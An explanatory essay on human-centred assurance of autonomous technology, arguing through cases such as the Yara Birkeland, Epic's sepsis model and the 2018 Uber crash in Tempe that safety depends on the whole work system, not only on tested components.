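# Human-centred assurance of AI and autonomous technology: the work-system approach

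## Assurance, autonomy and socio-technical systems

Assurance uses argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated setting. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, railways and factory machines. Human-centred assurance of artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous technology also covers the people, tasks, equipment, organisations and surroundings that the technology works among. It involves assessing whether the interactions between all of these are acceptably safe, as well as whether the technology performs.

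The Yara Birkeland, for example, is a small Norwegian container ship that carries fertiliser about 11 nautical miles from a factory quay at Herøya to the deep-sea harbour at Brevik, a trip of roughly an hour. Two years after the ship's christening, its owner, Yara, reported that the ship could leave the quay, make the crossing and dock by itself while a navigator on board watched. People still moored it by hand, a crew of three stayed aboard to supervise, and an onshore control centre at Horten was about to take over some of the monitoring. In a trial that began in February 2026, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, one technician ashore supervised the Yara Birkeland and two other vessels at once, in contact with the crews on their bridges.

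A ship that navigates itself still depends on other services. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, list port and docking services, maintenance and navigational services among them, and argue that hazardous situations can arise from interactions between these services and the autonomous functions. For example, a ship may dock exactly where it should while a worker on the quay steps up to the mooring line, believing that someone on the bridge has seen him. The worker is in danger even though the navigation software has made no error. Whoever assures the ship must therefore assess whether it is acceptably safe to run with the specific route, quay, crew and shore centre involved, as well as whether it steers well.

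### Assurance and the safety case

The University of York's research page *Assurance* gives a similar definition, in which evidence-based safety cases should justify people's confidence that the system will do what they expect of it in a particular context. The definition includes context because safety depends heavily on it. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a humanoid robot that might be physically the same in a retirement home and in a factory, although the hazards and remedies differ.

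Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British government's defence science laboratory, states that confidence of this kind is not a guarantee. It also advises assurers to try to make the system misbehave. Assurers who find no negative evidence probably have not looked hard enough.

Much of the human-centred work on assurance comes from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a partnership between the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation. The foundation's page on the project, *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, gives its dates as 2017 to 2028. The centre grew out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which supported 22 demonstrator projects in sectors from healthcare to quarrying. The centre's researchers have also written guidance on safety cases, including AMLAS for machine-learned components and SACE for whole autonomous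 systems.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It has four ingredients. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be true or false. Evidence is whatever bears on it: test results, analyses, records of how the developers built the system, experience in service. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the context is the set of conditions under which the claim should hold. Here is an invented example for a ship of this sort:

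- Claim: on the Herøya to Brevik route, an operator ashore who supervises three ships can take control of any one of them in time to avoid a collision.
- Argument: in every scenario that the analysts identified, the operator needs less time to notice, understand and act than the ship has left before a collision becomes unavoidable.
- Evidence: timed takeovers in a simulator and at sea, in which working operators supervised three ships and some of the alarms came together.

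The claim in this example includes its context, so the timings would no longer be enough to support it if there were a fourth ship or a busier route. According to Workboat365, the Norwegian approvals followed a similar logic, allowing one vessel in July 2025, two per operator that October, and a trial with three only after further internal testing. The words "that the analysts identified" are also a weakness in the example. McDermid and colleagues think that for many autonomous systems the only realistic way to look for hazards is scenario by scenario, so the assurer must then show that the scenarios are sufficient.

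A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, whether or not any part is broken. A ship under way that nobody can take control of is in a hazardous condition even if it arrives undamaged. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Dstl defines it through the likelihood and consequences of failure, and adds exposure, meaning how many systems are in use and for how long. A fleet that runs for years therefore needs more assurance than a few craft on a brief trial. The word "failure" is a little narrow, though, because the worker on the quay could be harmed while every component is working properly.

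No ship is free of risk, so assurers need a standard for what counts as "acceptably safe". In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships, which says that builders and operators should meet safety standards equivalent to those for conventional ships (IMO, 2026). The code has been in effect on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026, and MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives 1 January 2032 as the planned date for a mandatory version. Equivalence is a reasonable standard but awkward to apply, because an assurer has to know what keeps a conventional ship safe, and a large part of that is work by the crew that does not appear on any equipment list.

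### What changes when machines decide

Autonomous technology takes decisions or actions that people used to take, often using machine learning. Definitions of autonomy differ in strictness. McDermid and colleagues define an autonomous system as one that can operate independently of human control. Dstl distinguishes autonomy from high automation by the ability to respond to situations that nobody anticipated or programmed for, and notes that this ability is valuable but also makes assurance difficult.

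Neither definition means that people are no longer involved. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) found an apparent contradiction in an advanced draft of the IMO code, which defines autonomous ships by control without human assistance but then requires human oversight and a minimum crew. The wording may well need tidying as law, but it describes current practice fairly accurately. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, reports that the Marit, an electric ship built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, still carries two people while it awaits final approval, and that three ships now share a chief engineer who works ashore. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, on board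 or not.

Driverless transport systems have operated for decades. McDermid and colleagues cite London's Docklands Light Railway, where physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. They note that such systems have good safety records. Newer systems lack these safeguards and are difficult to assure for several reasons.

One difficulty is that people can only partly specify the goal. A driver going from York to London works out the details on the way, such as when to pull over for an ambulance or how far to trust a cyclist's hand signal. The designers of an autonomous car must either settle such details in advance or leave them to the machine. Dstl explains why this weakens the safety case. In conventional engineering, engineers break a clear intention down into precise requirements and test each one, and the results add up to evidence about the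 whole system. When the intention is vague, the breakdown is less precise and the separate pieces of evidence do not combine as well.

Autonomous systems also operate in open environments, where they will sooner or later meet conditions their designers did not plan for. McDermid and colleagues warn that handing control back to a person at that moment may be impracticable or unethical. In January 2026 the Japanese classification society ClassNK certified the Hokuren Maru No. 2, a 173-metre cargo ship, for autonomous navigation. *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) describes the ship's route as busy with fishing vessels and subject to fog and rough weather. The developers reported an average operational rate of 96 per cent for the navigation system in its first tests, and they have since improved the system. An assurer would still want to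 know what happened the rest of the time and who was available to deal with it.

An autonomous system may also learn some of its behaviour from data. McDermid and colleagues describe such a system as repeatedly sensing its surroundings, building an understanding of them, deciding what to do and acting. Developers can use machine learning for the understanding, the deciding or both. They train the component on examples instead of writing out what it should do, so a rule like "slow down when approaching an obstacle" may exist only as a pattern in the training data, with no line of code for a reviewer to check. The system can go wrong by misunderstanding its surroundings, or by understanding them correctly but choosing a poor action.

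McDermid and colleagues want to supplement established safety engineering and do not conclude that it has failed. In their view, the most fundamental challenge is that machines now make decisions without any of the contextual understanding that people teach each other and pick up as they grow up. On a ship or a hospital ward, much of that understanding is about other people, such as who is reliable, who is overloaded and who has not been informed.

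### Socio-technical systems and emergence

A socio-technical system consists of people, technology and organisation, and its results depend on how they interact. Examples include a container service and an ambulance control room. Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the discipline that studies and designs these interactions. Its subject is the fit between people and every other element of the system, including their tasks, tools, organisation and the world outside it. This is broader than the chairs and screen layouts that outsiders often associate with the discipline.

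Safety in a socio-technical system is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the interactions of the parts and no part has it alone. Traffic jams are also emergent. One driver on a busy motorway brakes slightly, the driver behind brakes a little harder to be safe, and some way back the cars come to a halt, even though no car has broken down and no driver has done anything foolish. Inspecting every vehicle would not explain the jam, because it results from the spacing between the cars and the drivers' reactions to one another.

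A collision on Lake Erie in August 2024 was similar in some ways. A laboratory of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was running an uncrewed research craft, less than five metres long, in a mode that held it in place. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) explains that the craft returned by itself to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. Its pilot was monitoring it passively from his home, with the craft's cameras off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. A 45-foot pleasure boat travelling at about 20 knots ran over it. The boat's radar was off, as was its receiver for the radio signals that vessels use to broadcast their positions, which the rules permit for a boat of that size. Only about a foot of the craft's hull was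 above the water, and the waves were three feet high. The boat's operator escaped with minor injuries.

According to these accounts, the holding function worked as its designers intended and the boat complied with the regulations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and criticised how hard the craft was to see, how NOAA had judged the risk from local traffic and how little monitoring there was. Each of these is a fault only in relation to the others. A nearly invisible craft would endanger nobody on an empty lake, and a pilot with a live camera feed might have had time to move it. The accident is relevant to the assurance of autonomous craft, though it is no evidence about machine-learned navigation, because this craft was much simpler than a ship that plans its own course. The NTSB recommended that NOAA match the monitoring to the craft's actual level of autonomy,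 the waters it is in and the mode it is running in. A test of the holding function alone would not have covered any of these.

### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

To analyse interactions like these, an assurer needs to know what people do in practice. Human factors specialists distinguish work-as-imagined, the work that procedures and designers describe, from work-as-done, the work that people carry out. The two differ in most workplaces because no written procedure covers every interruption, missing tool or late delivery, so people adjust. Carelessness is seldom the main reason. The adjustments usually keep the work going safely, and because nothing goes wrong, nobody writes them down.

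The plan for supervising several ships from land is a good example of work-as-imagined. Krogness explains that in normal operation the crew ashore see only the most critical information on their screens. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts them and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at once, another shore crew takes over responsibility. The technician who worked the first three-ship shift gave Workboat365 a less tidy account. Good tools help, he said, but "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". The project's coordinator had expected the job to be all about technology but found that the real work was on mindsets, procedures and trust between the teams at sea and on land.

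Two remarks in an upbeat trade report are weak evidence, but they matter here because the next steps in the Norwegian plan, subject to approval, are to move the navigator ashore and then the captain. Results from a trial with crews aboard partly reflect what those crews told the operator, and a later service without them would have to rely on the screens and alarms. An assurer who had read only the design documents would have no reason to ask what will replace the information the crews passed on.

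## Why assuring the technology alone is not enough

Even when a developer has tested a product thoroughly, there is a case for also studying the ward or street where people will use it. The argument is based on the work system, meaning the people, tasks, tools and technology, organisation, physical environment and external environment that together produce work.

1. Assurance concerns outcomes in a particular setting.
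2. The whole work system produces those outcomes.
3. Interactions within the work system can be unsafe even though every component meets its specification.
4. So tests of the components cannot, by themselves, establish that the outcomes will be acceptably safe.

Step 4 follows from the other three. If the components would pass the same tests in a safe work system and in an unsafe one, the assurer cannot tell from a pass which one she has. Component tests can still show that a system is unsafe, and every safety case needs them. How much more an assurer needs depends on how often sound components lead to bad outcomes in practice, which is an empirical question.

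### Performance in a new setting

Premise 1 is close to a definition, since assurance is about behaviour in a stated setting. It matters because products do not perform equally well everywhere, so one good test is not enough for every hospital. Some of the best evidence for this variation comes from medicine.

In 2019 Tschandl and colleagues compared people with algorithms from a 2018 competition at classifying pigmented skin lesions from images. *What is AI?*, a 2020 review, reports that the 511 human readers came from the World Dermoscopy Congress and included qualified dermatologists, trainees and general practitioners. According to Preston and colleagues, the algorithms were more accurate than clinicians on images similar to their training data, but their accuracy fell significantly on images from outside that data.

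Those algorithms are now outdated, but the test images are still in use. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) describes a study of how people work with a much newer model, and the study's images came from the same 2018 competition. Each batch of ten contained two melanomas, three ordinary moles and one each of five other conditions. Reusing a test set makes models easier to compare, but it is a poor guide to a clinic, where the mix of patients is probably very different.

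The other well-known case is a hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction of the body to infection. Epic Systems, one of the largest makers of electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024) report that the model was trained on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. They also cite two validations that measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. The sepsis model got between 0.76 and 0.88 across several facilities in Colorado, but 0.63 at a facility elsewhere.

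Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each health system can tune on records of its own past patients. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

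The product improved a great deal, but the sites still differed. The model scores patients from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers the alert. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set this threshold at 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, the same product would catch fewer cases there than expected.

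Most alerts would also be false. In the Michigan data, about 41 of every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis. At the threshold of 14, the alert goes off for about 25 of those 41 patients and about 163 (17 per cent) of the other 959, so roughly seven in eight of the patients it flags do not have sepsis. At the other three sites, between 20 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had it, which is better but still means many false alarms for a busy ward.

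Even these figures depend on how predictions are counted. The model produces a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways. The second version had an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. The share of positive predictions that were correct also fell, from 14.5 to 4 per cent. A hospital choosing a product will probably see the higher figures, but the experience of the nurse who answers the alerts may be closer to the lower ones.

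### Changed data and changed work

A model can be less useful in a new place because the data have changed. Different patients, cameras or record-keeping can make its outputs worse. It can also be less useful because the work differs from what the developers expected. The outputs may then be as good as ever, but people receive them at the wrong moment, cannot act on them, or already have the information. These problems need different remedies, since retraining a model will not help a nurse whose alert arrives during an emergency.

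One way to tell whether a problem lies in the technology or in the work is to run the model silently, so that nobody on the ward sees its scores. Wong and colleagues had such scores for the original sepsis model, which kept running in the background after the hospitals switched their alerts to the new one. If the silent scores are poor, the problem is in the data or the model. If they are good but patients do no better once the alerts are live, the assurer should look at the work.

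The loss that Tschandl and colleagues found came from changed data, because everyone in the study was doing the same artificial task of reading images. Another skin study hints at the other kind of loss, which comes from a change in the task. In *Assessment of deep neural networks* (2020), an algorithm's first choice of diagnosis was right for 49.2 per cent of 10,315 hospital cases, against 68.2 per cent for the attending physicians. In a separate test, 44 dermatologists read images of 30 cases each, and the algorithm was about as good as they were at telling malignant lesions from benign ones. The two comparisons also measured different things, since one was about exact diagnoses and the other about malignancy. But part of the explanation is probably that attending physicians can question and examine the patient, which helps them make a diagnosis, while dermatologists in a reading test have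 only the pictures.

Owoyemi and colleagues provide direct but limited evidence about how clinicians worked with the sepsis alert. They interviewed five resident doctors and five nurses at a Chicago hospital in late 2023. All ten had recently used the first version; six were positive about it, two were neutral and two were negative. All five who saw it once a day or less liked it, but only one of the five who saw it several times a day did. Intensive care staff found the constant alerts stressful. After operations, the alerts were predictable and therefore not much use. Staff could not reopen an alert once it had been closed, and the screen did not explain clearly what had triggered it, so nurses had trouble discussing it with doctors. Clinicians also dismissed alerts for patients they were already checking for sepsis.

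The ten interviews, all at one hospital, revealed a type of problem that an AUROC does not measure. An alert about a patient who is already under investigation gives staff no new information, but it still counts as a success in the statistics if the patient turns out to have sepsis. The interviews cannot establish how common these problems are, and they do not show that any patient came to harm.

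Changes in the work can also change the data. The original model used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its poor results. Doctors usually order antibiotics after they begin to suspect an infection, so the score partly reflected what the staff already thought. If a hospital persuades its doctors to prescribe earlier or later, it also changes the model's data. Local tuning is a good remedy for a mismatch with last year's records, but somebody has to notice when the ward's way of working has changed since then.

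### The Tempe crash

Premise 2 is about what produces outcomes, and probably its best-documented test is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself around an 11.2-mile test loop at night, with one operator in the driver's seat, when it hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's records and cameras.

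| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classes her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Class switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted path is either static or along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Class changes to bicycle, predicted first as static and then as travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
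| 1.5 | Class changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around the object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Class changes to bicycle, in the car's path; a one-second pause on braking begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Pause ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Begins to steer left |

The software detected the woman in good time but never classed her as a pedestrian. Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. The designers had not provided for people who cross away from a crosswalk. They had limited automatic braking to 0.71 g, although the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. If a situation called for harder braking than the limit, the software waited one second before doing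 anything. The designers wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and they counted on the operator to take over during that second, but no sound alerted her when it began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down. Investigators worked out that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react in time. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely goes wrong.

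Uber had made that distraction both more likely and more dangerous. Until the autumn of 2017, its test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and another to log events. After a new tablet made logging easier, the company gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera in each car faced the operator. Supervisors rarely looked at the video, even though the company identified 18 operators between April 2017 and February 2018 who had broken its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan.

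Public authorities asked developers for very little. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal standards for vehicles, invited them to submit safety reports voluntarily and did not approve or reject the reports. Arizona required no application before a company began testing. Seventeen days before the crash, its governor ordered companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement, but this did not apply to tests with an operator aboard. The designers, the company and the state were thus all relying on the operator, who was watching television, to keep the car safe.

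A sceptic could blame the crash on bad software and a careless operator without bringing in a work system, and would be partly right. After the crash, Uber simulated the same events with software from September 2018, and the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Although Uber ran the simulation itself and knew what was coming, the result suggests that better software might well have saved the woman's life. An attentive operator, or a second one, might also have saved her. Premise 2 requires that the effect of any one part depends on the others, not that every part contributed equally, and the NTSB did not think they did. Its investigators took much the same view as premise 2 when they concluded that the danger from the software's limitations depended on the other layers of protection around it.

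Assuring the technology would not be enough even if the car needed no operator. Full autonomy changes which people matter and may well reduce their number, but it does not remove them all. Other road users remain, such as the woman with the bicycle and the drivers behind the car. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of them, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes. The report gives no reason, and human drivers also get hit from behind. Some of the drivers may not have expected the car to brake as it did, which no one could find out by examining the car alone. People would also still maintain the vehicles, choose the routes and decide how closely to supervise the service. According to Preston and colleagues, autonomous cargo vessels could disrupt relationships between ship owners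 and cargo owners.

### Specifications and operating domains

Premise 3 is that interactions can be unsafe even when every component meets its specification. The Tempe crash is an imperfect example. The car reported no sensor or system failure, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed, but software that cannot recognise a pedestrian in 5.6 seconds is poor by most people's standards, whatever its specification required. The collision on Lake Erie, where a boat ran over a research craft that was holding its position as intended, fits the premise more closely.

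One part of the Tempe story does fit it well. The car was a Volvo XC90, which came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The brake unit also had no rule for deciding which system's commands to follow if both sent them at once. The two companies therefore had Volvo's safety systems switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking active, in 20 variations of how the pedestrian might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are somewhat optimistic. Still, the experimental car was in some respects worse at avoiding a collision than a standard XC90, because the two systems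 did not work together. Uber later fixed this by changing its radar frequencies and agreeing with Volvo on which system should have priority.

Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call the general problem systemic failure, which they define as failure that arises from interactions between the behaviours of a system's components, or from the system's interactions with its environment or dependence on it. The term also covers failures involving poor decisions by managers or regulators, as in Arizona.

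Writing better specifications is a serious answer to premise 3. Engineers can define an operating domain, the conditions in which the system may run, and test it thoroughly there. If the domain describes everything that matters, a system that meets its specification inside the domain will be safe there, and nobody needs to study anything else.

Uber's operating domain allowed the cars to drive themselves only on routes the company had already mapped, at up to 45 miles per hour, on urban and rural roads but not highways, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. It did not restrict testing at night. On the evening of the crash, the car was on its route, on a dry road, within the speed limit. The domain's restrictions on roads and weather did not address what pedestrians do in the middle of a block.

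A good operating domain would have included people crossing the road, as Uber's did not, but defining a good one depends partly on studying the work system, so it can hardly replace that study. Uber already had the information. Its trainers taught operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and even used motorised dummies for practice. Operators said that they met such pedestrians routinely. One part of the company was preparing staff for a hazard that another part had left out of the software's design. Anybody who had spent a few evenings in the cars could have found this gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done.

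There is also a limit to how complete any such description can be. Burton and McDermid call the difference between what people intend and what they specify the semantic gap. It widens as the surroundings become less predictable and as the machine makes more of the decisions. The case for assuring the technology alone is strongest where engineers control the surroundings, as they do on a driverless railway with barriers along the track. Component tests and a good specification may provide most of the assurance needed there, but they provide less of it on a city street at night.

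### Where the system ends

If outcomes depend on everything around the technology, it is hard to see where an assurer should stop. In Tempe, she might begin with the braking software and go on to the operator, the supervisors, the state government and even the paving. The wide strip of land between the carriageways beside the crash site had decorative brickwork in the shape of an X that looked like a footpath, though signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk 380 feet away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. Critics of the work-system approach can fairly ask whether a company that tests cars is now supposed to assess the landscaping too.

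The critics are right that the system has no natural edge, and Burton and McDermid list semi-permeable boundaries among the typical features of complex systems. But some boundaries are still better than others. An element belongs inside the boundary if a plausible change in it could make the assurer's claim false. Suppose the claim is that the car can drive safely along this road at night. Brickwork that encourages people to cross in the middle of a block matters a great deal if the software cannot handle people crossing there. If the software handles them well, the brickwork matters much less, and the assurer may be able to leave it out and note her reasons.

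Investigators also have to decide where to draw the boundary. The NTSB examined the emergency response in Tempe and the operator's sleep over the previous days, and ruled both out as factors. It did not investigate why people find television hard to resist. Component engineers draw boundaries too, and the problem between the two braking systems shows that theirs can be wrong. Methods for mapping a work system help with the choice, but none removes the need for judgement. An assurer who is short of money may be tempted to draw the boundary where her client's legal responsibility ends. If she states the boundary in the safety case, other people can at least challenge it.

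### Counting crashes instead

The last objection is that we can accept all three premises and still avoid the work of analysing the interactions. If the whole work system produces the outcomes, then measuring the outcomes accounts for every interaction, including those that no analyst has thought of. On this view, a fleet that has driven a long way and hurt few people is safe, and nobody needs to know exactly why.

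Outcome data do have that advantage, but they arrive late. Burton and McDermid mention a target of one hazardous event in ten million hours, a figure that has come up in European regulation of automated driving. If hazardous events happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below the target, a fleet would therefore have to run for about 30 million hours without a hazardous event. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would need a little over eight years.

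The Tempe route shows that a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times before the crash, or around 560,000 miles if each trip covered the full loop. None of the 37 earlier incidents involved a car hitting a pedestrian. By the same arithmetic, such a record can only rule out a rate of pedestrian collisions higher than about one in every 187,000 miles, which would not be enough assurance to hire a human driver.

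The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but Uber's changed. Its incident records begin in September 2016, when each car carried two people, and run past the change to a single operator. The earlier miles were therefore evidence about a different work system, even on the same streets. Burton and McDermid argue more generally that past data are an unreliable guide to future risk when the system and its surroundings keep changing. They add that conditions within an operating domain vary so much that extrapolating from those a fleet happened to encounter is difficult.

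Waymo and other driverless taxi companies now publish comparisons of their crash rates with those of human drivers. With enough miles, such a comparison can be strong evidence that an existing service injures fewer people than human drivers would on similar roads. An outsider should check how the company counted its crashes and whether the human drivers in the comparison drove on the same streets at the same hours. Even good figures describe a service that is already running, with its own maintenance, remote support and choice of routes. A company about to start in a new city, or one with a similar car but much less organisational support, cannot assume that the same figures will apply to its service.

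Burton and McDermid would use both kinds of evidence at different times. They describe a British proposal under which a manufacturer submits a safety case before deployment and a separate regulator monitors accident rates in service. If one manufacturer's vehicles do badly, the regulator works with that company to improve them. If every make has the same problem, the fault probably lies in the shared specifications and rules, and the regulator revises those.

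## What "human-centred" means, and what 22 projects did

Human-centred assurance covers interactions across the whole work system. According to Preston and colleagues, an assurer therefore has to know how people will interact with the technology, for what purposes and in what conditions, and whether workload, staffing levels and the mix of skills will help or hinder them. The assurer then has to decide what evidence would show that overall performance is acceptably safe.

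Most people who use the term "human-centred" mean something looser. It appears in the European Union's AI Act and in the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and a developer who applies it to a product may mean any of four things:

- The technology affects people.
- It serves a human need.
- The developers consulted the people who will use it or have a stake in it.
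- Somebody analysed the whole work system that the technology will join.

Only an analysis of the whole work system counts as human-centred assurance, but such an analysis doesn't automatically cover everything else on the list. A team could map a hospital ward from rotas and procedures without talking to a nurse, although the map would probably show work-as-imagined. Another could interview hundreds of nurses about a screen and never find out who watches the patients while the nurses look at it. A system can also be acceptably safe in all its interactions and still be useless to the people who work with it.

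### SafeSCAD and the attentive driver

SafeSCAD, a project on cars that share control with a driver, shows how much these meanings differ. Its researchers came from the University of Virginia, Carnegie Mellon University and York. The University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* explains that drivers find it very hard to stay attentive while the car drives itself, so the car needs a way to detect whether they could safely take over.

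The team trained a deep neural network, a type of machine-learned program, to predict how a driver busy with something else would behave in a takeover, including the driver's reaction time. Because such predictions are uncertain, the researchers developed ways to measure the uncertainty and designed a conventional controller that allows for it. Their method mathematically guarantees that the controller meets stated safety and performance requirements even though it relies on a neural network. In the prototype, the car uses lights, sounds or vibrations to alert a driver whose attention has dropped too low.

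SafeSCAD affects people, but so does every car, so this meaning of "human-centred" excludes almost nothing. SafeSCAD also serves a real need, as the Tempe crash showed. Preston and colleagues report that users took part in the evaluation, which counts as consultation, although people who try out a framework have less influence over it than people who help decide what to build.

SafeSCAD's final report called the framework human-centred. Preston and colleagues accept that the team studied the interaction between a person and an AI system, but they don't think the project was based on a human-centred perspective in their sense. The Tempe crash helps show what they would want to add. A monitor of this kind might have alerted Uber's operator in time, but it would not have shown the company whether one person could both watch the road and log events, or made supervisors look at the videos of operators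 using their phones.

The monitor could also change how people drive. A driver who knows that the car will buzz when she has looked away for too long may take silence as permission to keep looking away. An assurer would want to know whether drivers do this. A guarantee about the controller would not answer that question, because any such guarantee relies on assumptions about how drivers behave.

SafeSCAD was a proof of concept, which shouldn't be expected to include a study of staffing. But if a manufacturer copied the word "human-centred" from the final report into a safety case, readers could reasonably take it to mean that someone had done such a study.

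### Objections to the phrase itself

Some philosophers object to the phrase "human-centred AI". An objection that draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault begins with the phrase's implication that other AI is centred on something else, presumably machines. But nobody claims to practise machine-centred AI. People build AI for other people, usually for purposes they think are good. Anyone who calls one approach more human than another needs a settled idea of what is human, and such ideas have changed over the centuries and have often served to exclude whole groups. The label is also easy to adopt, because hardly anyone wants to oppose humans and a company that endorses human-centred AI has not committed itself to doing anything in particular.

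This is a strong objection if "human-centred" means only that a technology affects people or serves a need. Nearly every product would qualify, and it is often unclear whose need should count. Uber needed fewer staff per car and its operator wanted to watch a show, and both are human wants. The objection is weaker if the term means that developers consulted users, since they either did or did not, but somebody still has to choose which users to ask.

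Human-centred assurance mostly escapes the objection, because an assurer can analyse a work system without a theory of human nature. She needs to know what the operators, supervisors and pedestrians on a particular road actually do, and she can be wrong about it. The contrast with technology-centred assurance is also fair, because it concerns the scope of the analysis rather than anybody's values, and even public-spirited engineers may test only the software.

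According to the same critique, advocates of human-centred AI often want people to have more control over AI, partly to reduce harmful bias, even though that bias usually comes from people, through the data, the design or the way they read the results. Human control can still help, because one person can catch another's mistake, as editors do. But assurers should take the warning seriously, because a safety case can rely on the operator to intervene whenever there is a hazard, without any evidence that she can do so.

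*Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* (2025) is a later critique based on a close reading of prominent work in the field. It identifies five features in how that work pictures human beings: universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. As an alternative, it offers Hannah Arendt's view that human life is essentially political. Individualism is probably the most relevant to assurance, because many hazards in a work system arise between people, for example when two colleagues each think the other is keeping watch. A program that predicts when one driver can take over can miss such hazards even if it predicts very well.

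### The review of 22 projects

Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 demonstrator projects, across nine sectors, from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme to find out how often teams that work on the safety of autonomous technology analyse the whole work system. They published the review in the proceedings of the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in February 2025.

| Sector | Projects | Examples of the work |
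|---|---|---|
| Health and social care | 7 | Robots for assisted living; AI advice on treating sepsis; medication management |
| Automotive | 4 | Driver takeover; explanations of a car's decisions |
| Maritime | 3 | Fault detection on uncrewed vessels; the law on remote control centres |
| Manufacturing | 2 | Robots that work beside people |
| Aviation | 2 | Inspection drones; decision tools for air traffic control |
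| Mining | 1 | Drones that inspect a mine |
| Space | 1 | Satellites that detect wildfires |
| Agriculture | 1 | Robots on soft-fruit farms |
| Quarrying | 1 | Construction machines that cooperate |

The reviewers first looked for places where projects had taken a human-centred approach, then judged in hindsight where one could have helped.

Engaging stakeholders was one of the most common human-centred approaches. One healthcare project questioned manufacturers to write guidance for developers and regulators. The project on uncrewed vessels held a panel to discuss transparency, data needs and how people and AI might work as a team. The assisted-living project surveyed medical staff, carers and potential users about what they would need from a robot in their daily routines. Preston and colleagues want future projects to involve both the people who will use a technology and other stakeholders,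 such as regulators, who may know the standards well but know little about the daily tasks involved.

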